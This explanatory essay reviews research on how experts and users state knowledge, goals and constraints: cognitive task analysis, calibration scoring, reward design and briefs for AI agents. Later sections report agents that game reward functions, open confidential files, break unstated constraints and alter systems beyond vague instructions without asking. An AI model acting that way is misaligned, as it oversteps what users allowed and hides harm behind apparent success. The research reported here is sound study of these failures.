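Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering such knowledge. The website Global Cognition cites a count of more than 100 variants. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists the main techniques, which an analyst might combine like this:

1. Watch experts do the task, sometimes while they think aloud.
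2. Ask each expert to recount particular difficult cases, since a real case is less likely to produce a textbook answer.
3. Go back over each decision and ask what the expert noticed, what else they considered, and what would have made them act differently.
4. Compare the accounts of several experts and ask them to correct the combined description.

Eliciting expert knowledge takes a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that they spent about 30 hours analysing one procedure. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide for surgeons, suggests interviewing more than 15 experts over three to six months.

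### How much surgeons leave out

Sullivan and colleagues, who included the psychologist Richard Clark, filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a trainee. They told the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory and answered an interviewer's questions about it. From the interviews, the researchers drew up a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, and checked how many each surgeon had mentioned while teaching. (The article's text gives 14 decisions, but its appendix lists 16, which fits the percentages better.)

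| | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% of steps | 50% of steps | 43% of decisions |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Their department considered all three to be outstanding teachers.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck. This time, three more surgeons helped the researchers draw up the list of 46 items. While teaching, the surgeons left out an average of 51% of the 27 actions, 71% of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, and 73% of the five decisions. In the interviews, they described 20 of the 46 items without help and 31 after an interviewer prompted them. Prompting therefore brought out about 11 items that they hadn't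 thought to mention, but they still missed 15.

Not all of these omissions were failures of memory. The colonoscopy list included getting the patient's consent, which a surgeon might think too obvious to mention. It also included judging how hard one can push without causing harm, which a trainee would need to know. The lists combined several surgeons' accounts, so they may have contained steps that a particular surgeon doesn't take. But they left out anything that none of the surgeons could put into words, so those steps weren't counted as omissions.

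Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that experts in a variety of fields often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. There is some evidence that trainees benefit from getting this information. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* cites research on hip replacement in which training based on cognitive task analysis led to faster operations with fewer errors.

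Sullivan and colleagues asked the surgeons whether they thought their descriptions had been complete, but didn't report the answers. The study therefore shows that experts omit a great deal, but not whether they know it. Since the researchers had asked them to be thorough, the surgeons probably didn't realize how much they had left out.

These results also complicate the finding, from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, that people can feel just as sure of a familiar procedure after explaining it. They may have judged their understanding accurately, but they may also have left out steps without noticing. For example, a consultant could write down how they normally book a trip, miss some steps, and still feel sure of the description.

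### Overconfidence in estimates

Experts who have plenty to say may still misjudge how accurate it is. Researchers often test this by asking for a 95% interval, a range that the expert is 95% sure contains the true value. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), a review of the field, reports that in some studies perhaps as few as 65% of these intervals contained the true value.

The review suggests several reasons why experts seem overconfident. People who have just given a best guess may not move far enough away from it. Experts may feel that a narrow range makes them look more knowledgeable. Researchers may also pick questions with surprising answers, in which case the experts aren't as overconfident as they seem.

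People may not treat 95% as an exact figure either. In an experiment from the same review, participants in a training course imagined driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, normally a 33-minute journey. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure they wouldn't exceed, and others a time they were "almost sure" they wouldn't exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people may use "95%" to mean "very likely". Similarly, a consultant who is "90% sure" of an email may only mean that they are very sure.

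### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method that tests experts instead of relying on how sure they say they are. Experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the questions of interest were about future ones.

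Suppose an analyst who wants to forecast air fares asks two experts to estimate last year's average fare on each of ten routes. For each route, each expert gives a 90% interval and a middle value, which they think the true fare is equally likely to be above or below. Expert A's intervals are €100 wide, and four of the ten contain the true fare. Expert B's are €300 wide, and nine of the ten contain it. Expert A is overconfident by 50 percentage points. If each of Expert A's intervals had an independent 90% chance of containing the true fare, the chance that four or fewer would contain it would be about 1 in 6,800.

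The classical model also takes into account where the true values fall. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% should be below the interval, 45% between its lower end and the middle value, 45% between the middle value and its upper end, and 5% above it. Call these expected shares $p_k$ and the actual shares $s_k$. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the calibration score for $N$ seed questions as

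$$C = P\Big(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N\sum_k s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\Big)$$

This is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly. If three of the true fares are below Expert A's intervals, three are above, and the other four are inside, two on each side of the middle value, the sum is 0.75. Multiplying it by $2N$ gives 15, and the chance of a result at least that large is about 0.002.

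An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the method also has an information score:

$$I = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the share of the plausible range that the $k$-th of the four parts covers. Suppose this range is €1,000 wide for every route and both experts' intervals are in the middle of it.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True fares in each of the four parts | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5, 0 |
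| Calibration score | 0.002 | 0.68 |
| Information score | 1.76 | 0.79 |
| Calibration × information | 0.003 | 0.54 |
| Weight | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights, and usually drops experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. Expert A's narrower intervals barely raise A's weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores.

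### How well performance weighting works

Experts often do badly on seed questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) analysed 516 experts in 49 studies and found that only 133 had a calibration score above 0.05. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 490 should have scored above that level. Overconfidence can cause a low score, but so can estimates that are consistently too high.

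Chance doesn't explain most of the differences in calibration between experts. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating made-up experts whose answers were a mix of real experts' answers. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts differed only by chance.

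The same researchers then calculated weights from some of the seed questions and tested the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their advantage came from narrower forecasts, though their average calibration score was a little lower (0.43 against 0.54).

Critics have raised several objections:

- *Unfair tests.* *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, and judged the results with the formula that had produced the weights. Setting questions aside solves only the first problem. On the second, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cite a large analysis with a simpler measure. In 74% of predictions for questions set aside,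 the middle value of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than that of the equally weighted one.
- *Too few questions.* According to Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Bolger and Rowe argued that ten seed questions can't show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that their evaluation had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. But individual weights can be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, leaving out different sets of three could move the same expert's weight from 0 to 1.
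- *Related questions.* If a rise in fuel prices pushes up fares on every route, an expert who didn't foresee it may get most of them wrong because of one mistake. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should fail 5% of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them when the questions were related. If the ten fares carried only as much information as six independent ones, Expert A's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.03.

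Some of the 383 experts who failed may therefore have been better calibrated than they seemed. There is fairly strong evidence that seed questions can improve a panel's forecast, but ten seed questions are too few to measure one person's calibration precisely. They can still reveal an extreme case like Expert A.

### Status and self-rated expertise

Experts would not need testing if people already knew which ones were best. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) studied 123 specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology at six workshops. The specialists introduced themselves, sometimes for only about a minute, and rated how well they and each colleague would do on factual questions from their field. They then answered five to ten of these questions.

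People's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85. Colleagues also gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But these ratings didn't significantly predict whose best guesses were most accurate in any of the workshops.

The workshops had only 13 to 25 participants each, so a weak relationship would have been easy to miss. In most of them, the people with higher ratings were slightly more accurate. Burgman and colleagues also reported how accuracy related to ratings by peers, not to self-ratings. The two kinds of rating had a correlation of 0.85, so even if peer ratings were unrelated to accuracy, self-ratings could correlate with it by as much as 0.53. The study is good evidence against choosing experts by reputation, but less conclusive about how well experts judge themselves.

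Other research suggests that status is a poor guide. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their age, title and type of employer made no clear difference to their accuracy or calibration, though those who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated. Expertise can still matter, however. In an experiment described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, teachers at a technical training institution were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions.

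Self-ratings are somewhat informative. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* reports a test of students' and researchers' knowledge of scientific methods. Self-described experts scored 81%, those who chose "sort of expert" 75%, and self-described non-experts 66%. But self-described non-experts with a degree in a methods subject scored 86%, higher than self-described experts with degrees in biology (83%) or psychology (79%). People seem to judge themselves partly by comparison with others who have similar training, so two language model users who both say they're good at writing prompts may mean quite different things.

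### Discussion instead of scores

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, relies on structured discussion rather than test scores. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and asks about their evidence and any interests they have at stake. Each expert makes their own estimate before seeing the others'. The group discusses the differences and agrees on a distribution that would represent the views of a "rational impartial observer" who had heard the whole discussion. The facilitator then tells the experts what this distribution implies so they can correct it.

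Discussion can uncover misunderstandings that would otherwise only lower an expert's score. Williams and colleagues asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten seed questions. The specialist who had claimed the most knowledge of the diagnostic tests did worst and got no weight under the classical model. Most of the poor performance came from four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four, the specialist would have had the largest weight (0.45). When the group discussed the questions, this specialist's views moved closer to the others'.

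Williams and colleagues then compared the two methods on the ten questions. The group's distributions scored better than the performance-weighted ones on two of three measures, while performance weighting gave more accurate middle values. The comparison was very small, and the group had an advantage because its members had already seen the questions. But Burgman and colleagues also found that average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops.

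A group can also become overconfident. Senior or forceful members may dominate, and the effort to agree may hide doubts. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the group's distributions tended to be narrower than those from the other methods. This could reflect either better knowledge or overconfidence, and it would be hard to tell which without seed questions.

### Seed questions about goals

The classical model tests people on questions with known answers before relying on their answers to other questions. Applying it to principals would require questions about their own goals whose answers someone could check. Nobody can look up how much the consultant values an extra hour of sleep the way an analyst can look up last year's fares. If people construct such preferences as they answer, there may be no earlier preference to check the answer against.

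The closest substitute is probably to have people predict their own later choices. The consultant could say which kind of itinerary they'd pick in each of 20 situations, give their confidence in each prediction, and then choose between real itineraries a month later. Cash and Oppenheimer measured how well people's stated weights predicted their choices in a second session, but didn't ask people to forecast how accurate those predictions would be.

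People's estimates of how complete their list of objectives is, or how likely their brief is to succeed, could serve the same purpose because they could later be checked against a master list or a finished draft.

All these predictions are still weaker tests than Cooke's. The consultant can make a prediction come true by sticking to it, whereas an expert can't change last year's fares. When a prediction fails, the later choice may be the mistake, as when someone plans to save more and then doesn't. Twenty choices made in one tired evening may be as closely related as fares that all depend on the price of fuel. People who predict small, familiar choices well may still misjudge what they want from a job or a new kind of machine.

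Predicting choices also wouldn't reveal the missing birthday if every itinerary offered got the consultant home by Friday. The interviews used in cognitive task analysis might work better, because an assistant could ask about a past trip that went wrong and what would have made the consultant turn it down. A consultant who remembers landing too late for a family dinner is more likely to think of the birthday on Saturday.

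## Experiments on people who write rules, rewards and prompts for machines

A robot that follows formal rules or maximizes a score works from exactly what its designer wrote, whereas a human assistant who reads "nothing too expensive" can guess what the consultant's employer will pay. Researchers can therefore compare what people think a specification will do with what it does, and they have done so in several experiments with rules and rewards. The evidence about prompts for language models is less direct, because in most of the prompt studies the researchers, not the users, left details out.

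### Checking formal rules

Engineers can state a robot's goal in temporal logic, a notation for claims about time such as "always stay out of this area" or "eventually reach the flag". Many of them believe these formulas are easy for people to understand. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but the authors.

The three researchers then ran a test. They showed 62 people games of capture the flag on a grid, each with a set of rules for the blue team, and asked whether the rules guaranteed that blue would win. There were three possible answers:

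- The rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
- The rules are invalid, because blue could follow them and still lose.

Participants each judged 30 cases, earned 67 cents per correct answer, and got 45% right on average. Picking one of the three answers at random would have given about 33%. But half of the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

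People did usually answer "valid", both when the rules were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan that fitted the rules and stopped when they found it. But the rules are valid only if every plan that fits them wins. The consultant would make the same mistake by rereading the email and picturing a good trip it could lead to, instead of looking for a bad trip it also allows.

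Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in the two differed by only 0.09 standard deviations. That figure could understate a real difference if some people were sure of everything and others of nothing. But the 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident overall, and among them there was no detectable difference. A group of 13 is too small to rule out a modest difference, but training clearly didn't give these people a strong sense of when they were wrong. Familiarity with formal methods was associated with somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.28).

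Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem, because participants did no better with the rules written in plain English, though they tended to prefer them. A more serious limitation is that participants were checking someone else's rules for a game they had just learned. An engineer knows what their own rule is for, which could help them spot a mistake or lead them to read the intended meaning into a formula that doesn't have it.

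Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) had people both read and write formulas in a related notation called linear temporal logic. The participants were students on a logic course and researchers who had already seen the notation.

| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
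| Writing a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing was leaving out "always". Suppose a designer wants a robot to return to its dock whenever its battery is low, and writes the equivalent of "if the battery is low, return to the dock". In this logic, a statement without a time word applies only to the first moment, so a robot that starts with a full battery would satisfy the rule even if its battery later ran out away from the dock. English speakers can leave out "always" here because any listener would assume it.

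About half of the larger group of students also misunderstood "until". In this notation, "the door stays closed until the train stops" requires the train to stop at some point. These students thought a train that ran forever with its door closed would satisfy the rule.

Since people read formulas better than they write them, reading one's own formula back should catch some errors. But it probably won't catch a misconception, because someone who believes that "always" is implied will still believe it when they check. Experts can miss such errors too. Greenman and colleagues began their research after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, though the audience had some knowledge of the logic.

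### Designing reward functions

Reward functions often award points step by step, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn the highest total.

Researchers have used a small game called Hungry-Thirsty to study how people design reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer decides how many points each combination of hunger and thirst is worth.

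This is easier to get wrong than it looks, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one agent both eats and drinks. Out of every 17 steps, it is neither hungry nor thirsty for 10, hungry but not thirsty for 3, and thirsty for 4. Another agent stands by the water and never eats, so it is always hungry but is thirsty for only one step in 11.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
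| Points when neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 1 |
| Points when hungry but not thirsty | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Points when thirsty | 0 | 0 |
| Average per step for the agent that eats and drinks | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Average per step for the agent that never eats | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Both reward functions rank the situations in the same sensible order, but an agent trained on the first one learns to starve. A designer who checks only whether better situations earn more points will approve both.

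In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues observed experienced practitioners designing rewards and found that they typically weighed how good each situation was by itself, although the agent maximizes the total over time. The practitioners believed they were describing what was good, but their numbers also determined how much of one situation the agent would give up for another. The researchers also found signs of overfitting, with people tuning a reward function until it worked with one learning algorithm, without knowing whether it would work with others.

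Muslimani and colleagues tested whether people can recognize a good reward function. They gave 11 practitioners an expert's ranking of 12 examples of an agent's behaviour, with video clips, and asked them to choose between pairs of reward functions. In 65% of choices, practitioners picked the function that led to better performance, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About six of the 11 did no better than chance.

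In other rounds, the practitioners also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with the expert. It compares examples two at a time. If $P$ is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function put in the same order, $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and there are no ties, the score is

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The researchers illustrate it with a self-driving car that earns 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A drive with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The reward function favors driving whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six, even though the penalty is five times the size of the reward.

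Practitioners chose correctly 93% of the time with the score, and 95% when they also had a chart. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had generated the "expert" ranking from the same measure of performance they used to decide which choice was right. Practitioners could do well just by picking the higher number. The 65% accuracy without the score is more interesting, because most practitioners couldn't reliably work out which reward function matched even with the ranking and the clips in front of them.

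Some participants knew they were struggling. One wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess", and 64% liked the unaided rounds least. The experts who checked formal rules, by contrast, were confident. This contrast is weak evidence, because there were only 11 participants and there is no published comparison of each person's confidence with their accuracy. But it suggests that people can recognize that a way of stating goals is hard to use, even if they can't tell which of their statements are wrong.

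### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for similar problems in published reward functions. Of the nine for which they could calculate the relevant scores, seven gave more points to a car that drove halfway and crashed than to one that stayed parked. The other two gave more points to the parked car, but both still rewarded unsafe driving. The researchers roughly estimated that, under the stricter of the two, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

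Some of these choices may have been deliberate. A designer might keep the crash penalty low because a car penalized too heavily early in training may learn never to move. One of the functions was also for a racing video game, where crashes injure no one. But designers who add points to speed up learning should keep them separate from the real goal. Eight of the closely studied papers used such points, and none kept them separate. That makes it hard for readers, and perhaps for the designers themselves, to tell a deliberate compromise from an error.

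Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. Each team wrote a function, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the function until the driving looked acceptable.

This process gives designers feedback, which people rarely get on their explanations of their own choices. Designers will notice if an agent drives in circles. But the feedback covers only one algorithm, trained for a limited time in one set of conditions. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they watched while tuning. A better-trained agent may find ways to earn points that the earlier ones didn't. Designers who have watched a reward function work therefore have good reason to trust it in those conditions, but much less reason to believe that it specifies their goal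 correctly.

Language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward functions, trains agents with them and revises them. The standard of success for these systems is the benchmark's own reward function. Two of the researchers watched clips of simulated robots that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned behaviours scored above 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well.

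There were only two raters, and they knew what the study was about. They agreed less about whether movements were natural (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed its task (0.83). Still, a robot that rocks in place is not what anyone rewarding walking wants. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automating the search for a reward function doesn't help if the score that guides the search leaves out something people care about.

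Researchers' hunches about the search were also often wrong. Of 30 design choices in these systems, some from earlier papers and some new, only four clearly improved the results.

### Criteria that change during grading

In Hungry-Thirsty, the goal stayed the same while people tried to state it. But someone who asks a language model for a report may not have decided what they want, and may find out only by reading drafts.

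In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied practitioners who graded language models' outputs. The practitioners needed criteria in order to grade, but grading led them to change their criteria, which the researchers called "criteria drift". Some of the new criteria depended on the particular outputs the practitioners had seen, so they could hardly have written them down in advance.

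Suppose the consultant decides to judge ten itineraries by price and number of stops. The sixth leaves at 6 a.m., and the consultant realizes that early departures are unacceptable. The consultant graded the first five by a standard they no longer hold, and may have approved another early flight. Whether the original criteria were a mistake depends on whether the consultant had always disliked early flights or only formed that preference on seeing the sixth itinerary.

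*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* offers some evidence from ordinary use. Three junior researchers used an AI research agent for two weeks, and the study collected 203 cases in which they reworded a question after reading an answer. In 176 of these (87%), the final version contained information that was missing from the first. The additions fell mainly into three groups, and some questions needed more than one:

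- 45% narrowed the scope, for example to a period or a population.
- 37% gave a more precise technical term.
- 33% stated a preference about the answer, such as which criteria it should use.

The percentages are high partly because the study counted only questions that people reworded. They also don't show that the researchers misjudged their first attempts. A researcher may send a short question on purpose, to see what comes back before putting in more effort, or may learn a technical term only from the answer. The study reports no ratings of how complete the researchers thought their questions were, which would help separate these possibilities.

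The 176 cases do show that seeing a result often leads people to say more. Similarly, the students found additional objectives only after being warned that their lists were probably incomplete. An unsatisfactory answer can serve as a warning if the person notices something is wrong with it.

### Why a good result may hide a bad brief

Whether people notice an omission depends on what they left out. *AM-Bench*, from October 2026, gave AI agents 48 computer tasks and either stated everything, made one kind of information ambiguous, or omitted it. When constraints were ambiguous or missing, the agents finished almost as many tasks but complied with the constraints much less often. This difference was largest when the constraints were missing.

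| Missing from the brief | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Users usually find out when they leave out the goal, because the work doesn't get done. If they leave out the constraints, the agent finishes slightly more often than with a complete brief, but every task it finishes breaks one of the missing constraints.

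These figures make it possible to work out how much a user could learn from seeing a task finished. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a brief is complete and thinks the only other possibility is a missing constraint. The task gets done. Since this happens 77.0% of the time with a complete brief and 77.5% of the time without the constraints, the user's confidence should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.770}{0.8 \times 0.770 + 0.2 \times 0.775} \approx 0.799$$

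or almost exactly what it was before. If the other possibility were a missing goal, the same success should raise the user's confidence to about 96%, and a failure should lower it to about 52%. A person who learned only from whether tasks got done could therefore become good at stating goals, and grow more confident in their briefs generally, without getting any better at stating constraints.

Even a close look at the finished product doesn't always reveal a problem. In one task, agents had to write a report from a website's access logs. One model produced twelve byte-for-byte identical reports, some from a complete brief and some from a brief with ambiguous constraints. In some of the runs, the agent had read confidential material it didn't need to open, which a user could discover only from a record of the agent's actions.

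The benchmark's designers wrote the constraints themselves and put restricted tools and confidential files within the agents' reach, which made omissions unusually damaging. Many everyday tasks have no hidden rule to break, and some of these agents might have behaved better with a person watching, so the figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary briefs go wrong. They are much better evidence that an agent can do well at completing tasks and badly at following constraints, or the reverse, so success at one doesn't reliably predict success at the other.

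*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that coding models, since overtaken by newer ones, can also give matching but wrong answers to repeated requests. One task was to find the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. A model kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. On a set of simple programming problems, models settled on a single wrong interpretation about 10% of the time with the original descriptions and over 50% of the time with deliberately flawed ones.

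### Whether agents point out what is missing

The user's own judgement would matter less if agents asked a question whenever a brief was incomplete. The human assistant might ask the consultant whether Saturday is too late to be home. In the AM-Bench tests, however, agents rarely asked when constraints were missing. The researchers estimated that if someone had answered every question the agents did ask, the share of fully successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

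This pattern occurs because an agent that doesn't know what to produce has something to ask about, and often can't go on until it gets an answer. But when a prohibition is missing, the brief still makes sense, so the agent doesn't notice that anything is missing.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied the wording of 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service. The coding agents worked without asking permission for each step, and some of the models were small and are now outdated. When the instruction named its target exactly and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest descriptions ("the old one"), this fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed something it shouldn't have in 75.1% of the cases where it acted.

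The agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but users could not count on them to be more careful when the stakes were higher. They were almost as willing to act on shared or live systems, where a mistake would be hard to undo, as on contained ones (64.0% against 65.5% of runs).

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, research agents' most common response to an incomplete question was to answer it without indicating that anything was missing. Sometimes an agent stated an assumption before answering, which lets the reader correct it. In three of the four types of incomplete question, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than those without. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the question was especially unclear, so this doesn't show that stating them did harm.

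Another safeguard is to have the agent request approval before it acts. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of such requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but if users approve them out of habit, their approval is weak evidence that an action matches what they wanted, much as silence was weak evidence in the choice blindness experiments.

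How often an agent asks questions also depends on things other than the brief. Across the five systems that Ji and colleagues tested, the share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. Given the same tasks and wordings, one model asked in 31.8% of runs inside one piece of software and 10.5% inside another. A user who learned from the first piece of software that no questions means a clear brief will be overconfident after switching to the second.

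## Experiments on whether people pick the method that serves them best

A consultant whose emails keep leading to disappointing trips can write more carefully or switch to another channel, such as the phone. Switching helps only if the other channel works better, so the consultant has to compare the two. Researchers have studied such comparisons mostly for messages, tasks and study methods, where success is easy to measure, and much less for goals.

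### Email and voice

Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, tested whether people know how badly their tone comes across in writing. In one experiment, 30 pairs of students worked from a list of statements, half sarcastic and half serious. Some students emailed the statements to their partners and others recorded them, and the partners judged which ones were sarcastic. According to a summary by Mark Vickers of the Institute for Corporate Productivity, the students who used email expected their partners to judge about 78% of the statements correctly. The partners judged only 56% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. The students who recorded their voices expected about the same success, and their partners judged 73% correctly.

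The senders were therefore overconfident by about 22 points over email but only about 5 points over voice. They expected the two to work equally well, when voice was actually 17 points better. The experimenters assigned the medium, so the senders didn't choose between them, but a person with these expectations would see no reason to choose voice over email.

Kruger and colleagues blame egocentrism, by which they mean the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when imagining someone else's. A person who types a sarcastic sentence hears the sarcasm in their head and finds it hard to imagine the sentence without it. Elizabeth Newton found a more extreme case in her 1990 Stanford dissertation. People tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs while hearing the tunes in their heads, and predicted that listeners would recognize about half of them. The listeners, who heard only the taps,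 recognized 3 out of 120.

Something similar could happen with the content of a message. The consultant knows about the birthday on Saturday, so "back at the end of the week" obviously means Friday to them, and neither they nor the recipient may notice that it could also mean Sunday. In the sarcasm experiment, people who read the emails believed they had judged the tone correctly about 90% of the time, so they would have had little reason to ask. Vickers reports that reading a message aloud in the opposite tone almost eliminated the senders' overconfidence.

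The experiment probably exaggerates how often ordinary emails fail, because the students had to convey statements from a list, while someone who writes their own email can add "just kidding". In *I get u*, Pollmann and Roos (2025) asked the senders and recipients of real messages to rate how positive each one was, from 1 to 9. For 171 text messages between friends, senders' intentions averaged 7.39 and recipients' impressions 7.25. For 61 emails from work or school, the averages were 6.92 and 7.07. Pollmann and Roos conclude that people interpret the tone of such messages correctly.

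But matching averages can hide errors that cancel out. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.33 for text messages and 0.38 for emails. For text messages, this means the difference between the sender's and recipient's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. It would have been about 2.0 if the researchers had paired each recipient's rating with a random sender's. The agreement may be better than this suggests, because most of the messages were friendly, so the ratings varied little. It could also be worse, because many senders never replied to the survey and people might have avoided submitting messages that had caused an argument. The senders made no predictions, so the study doesn't show whether they knew how well they would come across.

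Knowing the recipient well may make people more confident without making them clearer. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues argue in *The closeness-communication bias* (2010) that people overestimate how well they communicate with those close to them. Pollmann and Roos cite several studies in which friends thought they communicated better than strangers did but were no better. A consultant who has worked with the same assistant for years may have good evidence that their emails are clear, or may just feel that the assistant understands them.

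### Deciding which cases to hand over

People also have to compare methods when they decide whether to do a task themselves or delegate it. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) asked 449 people to classify 100 images of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten possible answers for each. Some could hand any image to an AI system and knew its overall accuracy. They earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. In a reverse arrangement, the AI handed images to people.

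| Who classified the images | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, handing some images to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, handing some images to people | 87.0% |
| Whichever of the two was right, if either was | 89.9% |

People would have done better to hand every image to the AI than to choose image by image. They did 13 points worse than when the AI divided the work by a simple rule. The AI estimated its chance of being right about each image and gave people the images where the estimate was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The rule worked partly because the AI was very well calibrated. Its estimates averaged 76.9%, and it was right 77% of the time.

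People may not have thought of such a rule, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 453 people. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to hand over every image they rated below 4, and automatically handed over those images for another group. Both groups handed over about a third of the images, compared with 13% in a group without the rule. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% without the rule to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation.

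Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they misjudged their own ability. Among images that at least 70% of people classified correctly, average certainty was higher for the easier ones. Among harder images, average certainty had no clear relation to how many people classified them correctly.

People's certainty ratings still had fairly good resolution. Without the rule, people were correct on 43% of the images they kept and rated 1, 52% of those rated 2, 68% of those rated 3 and 87% of those rated 4. The analysis of hard images also used averages across people, so it would miss a dog owner who knew they could recognize a particular breed.

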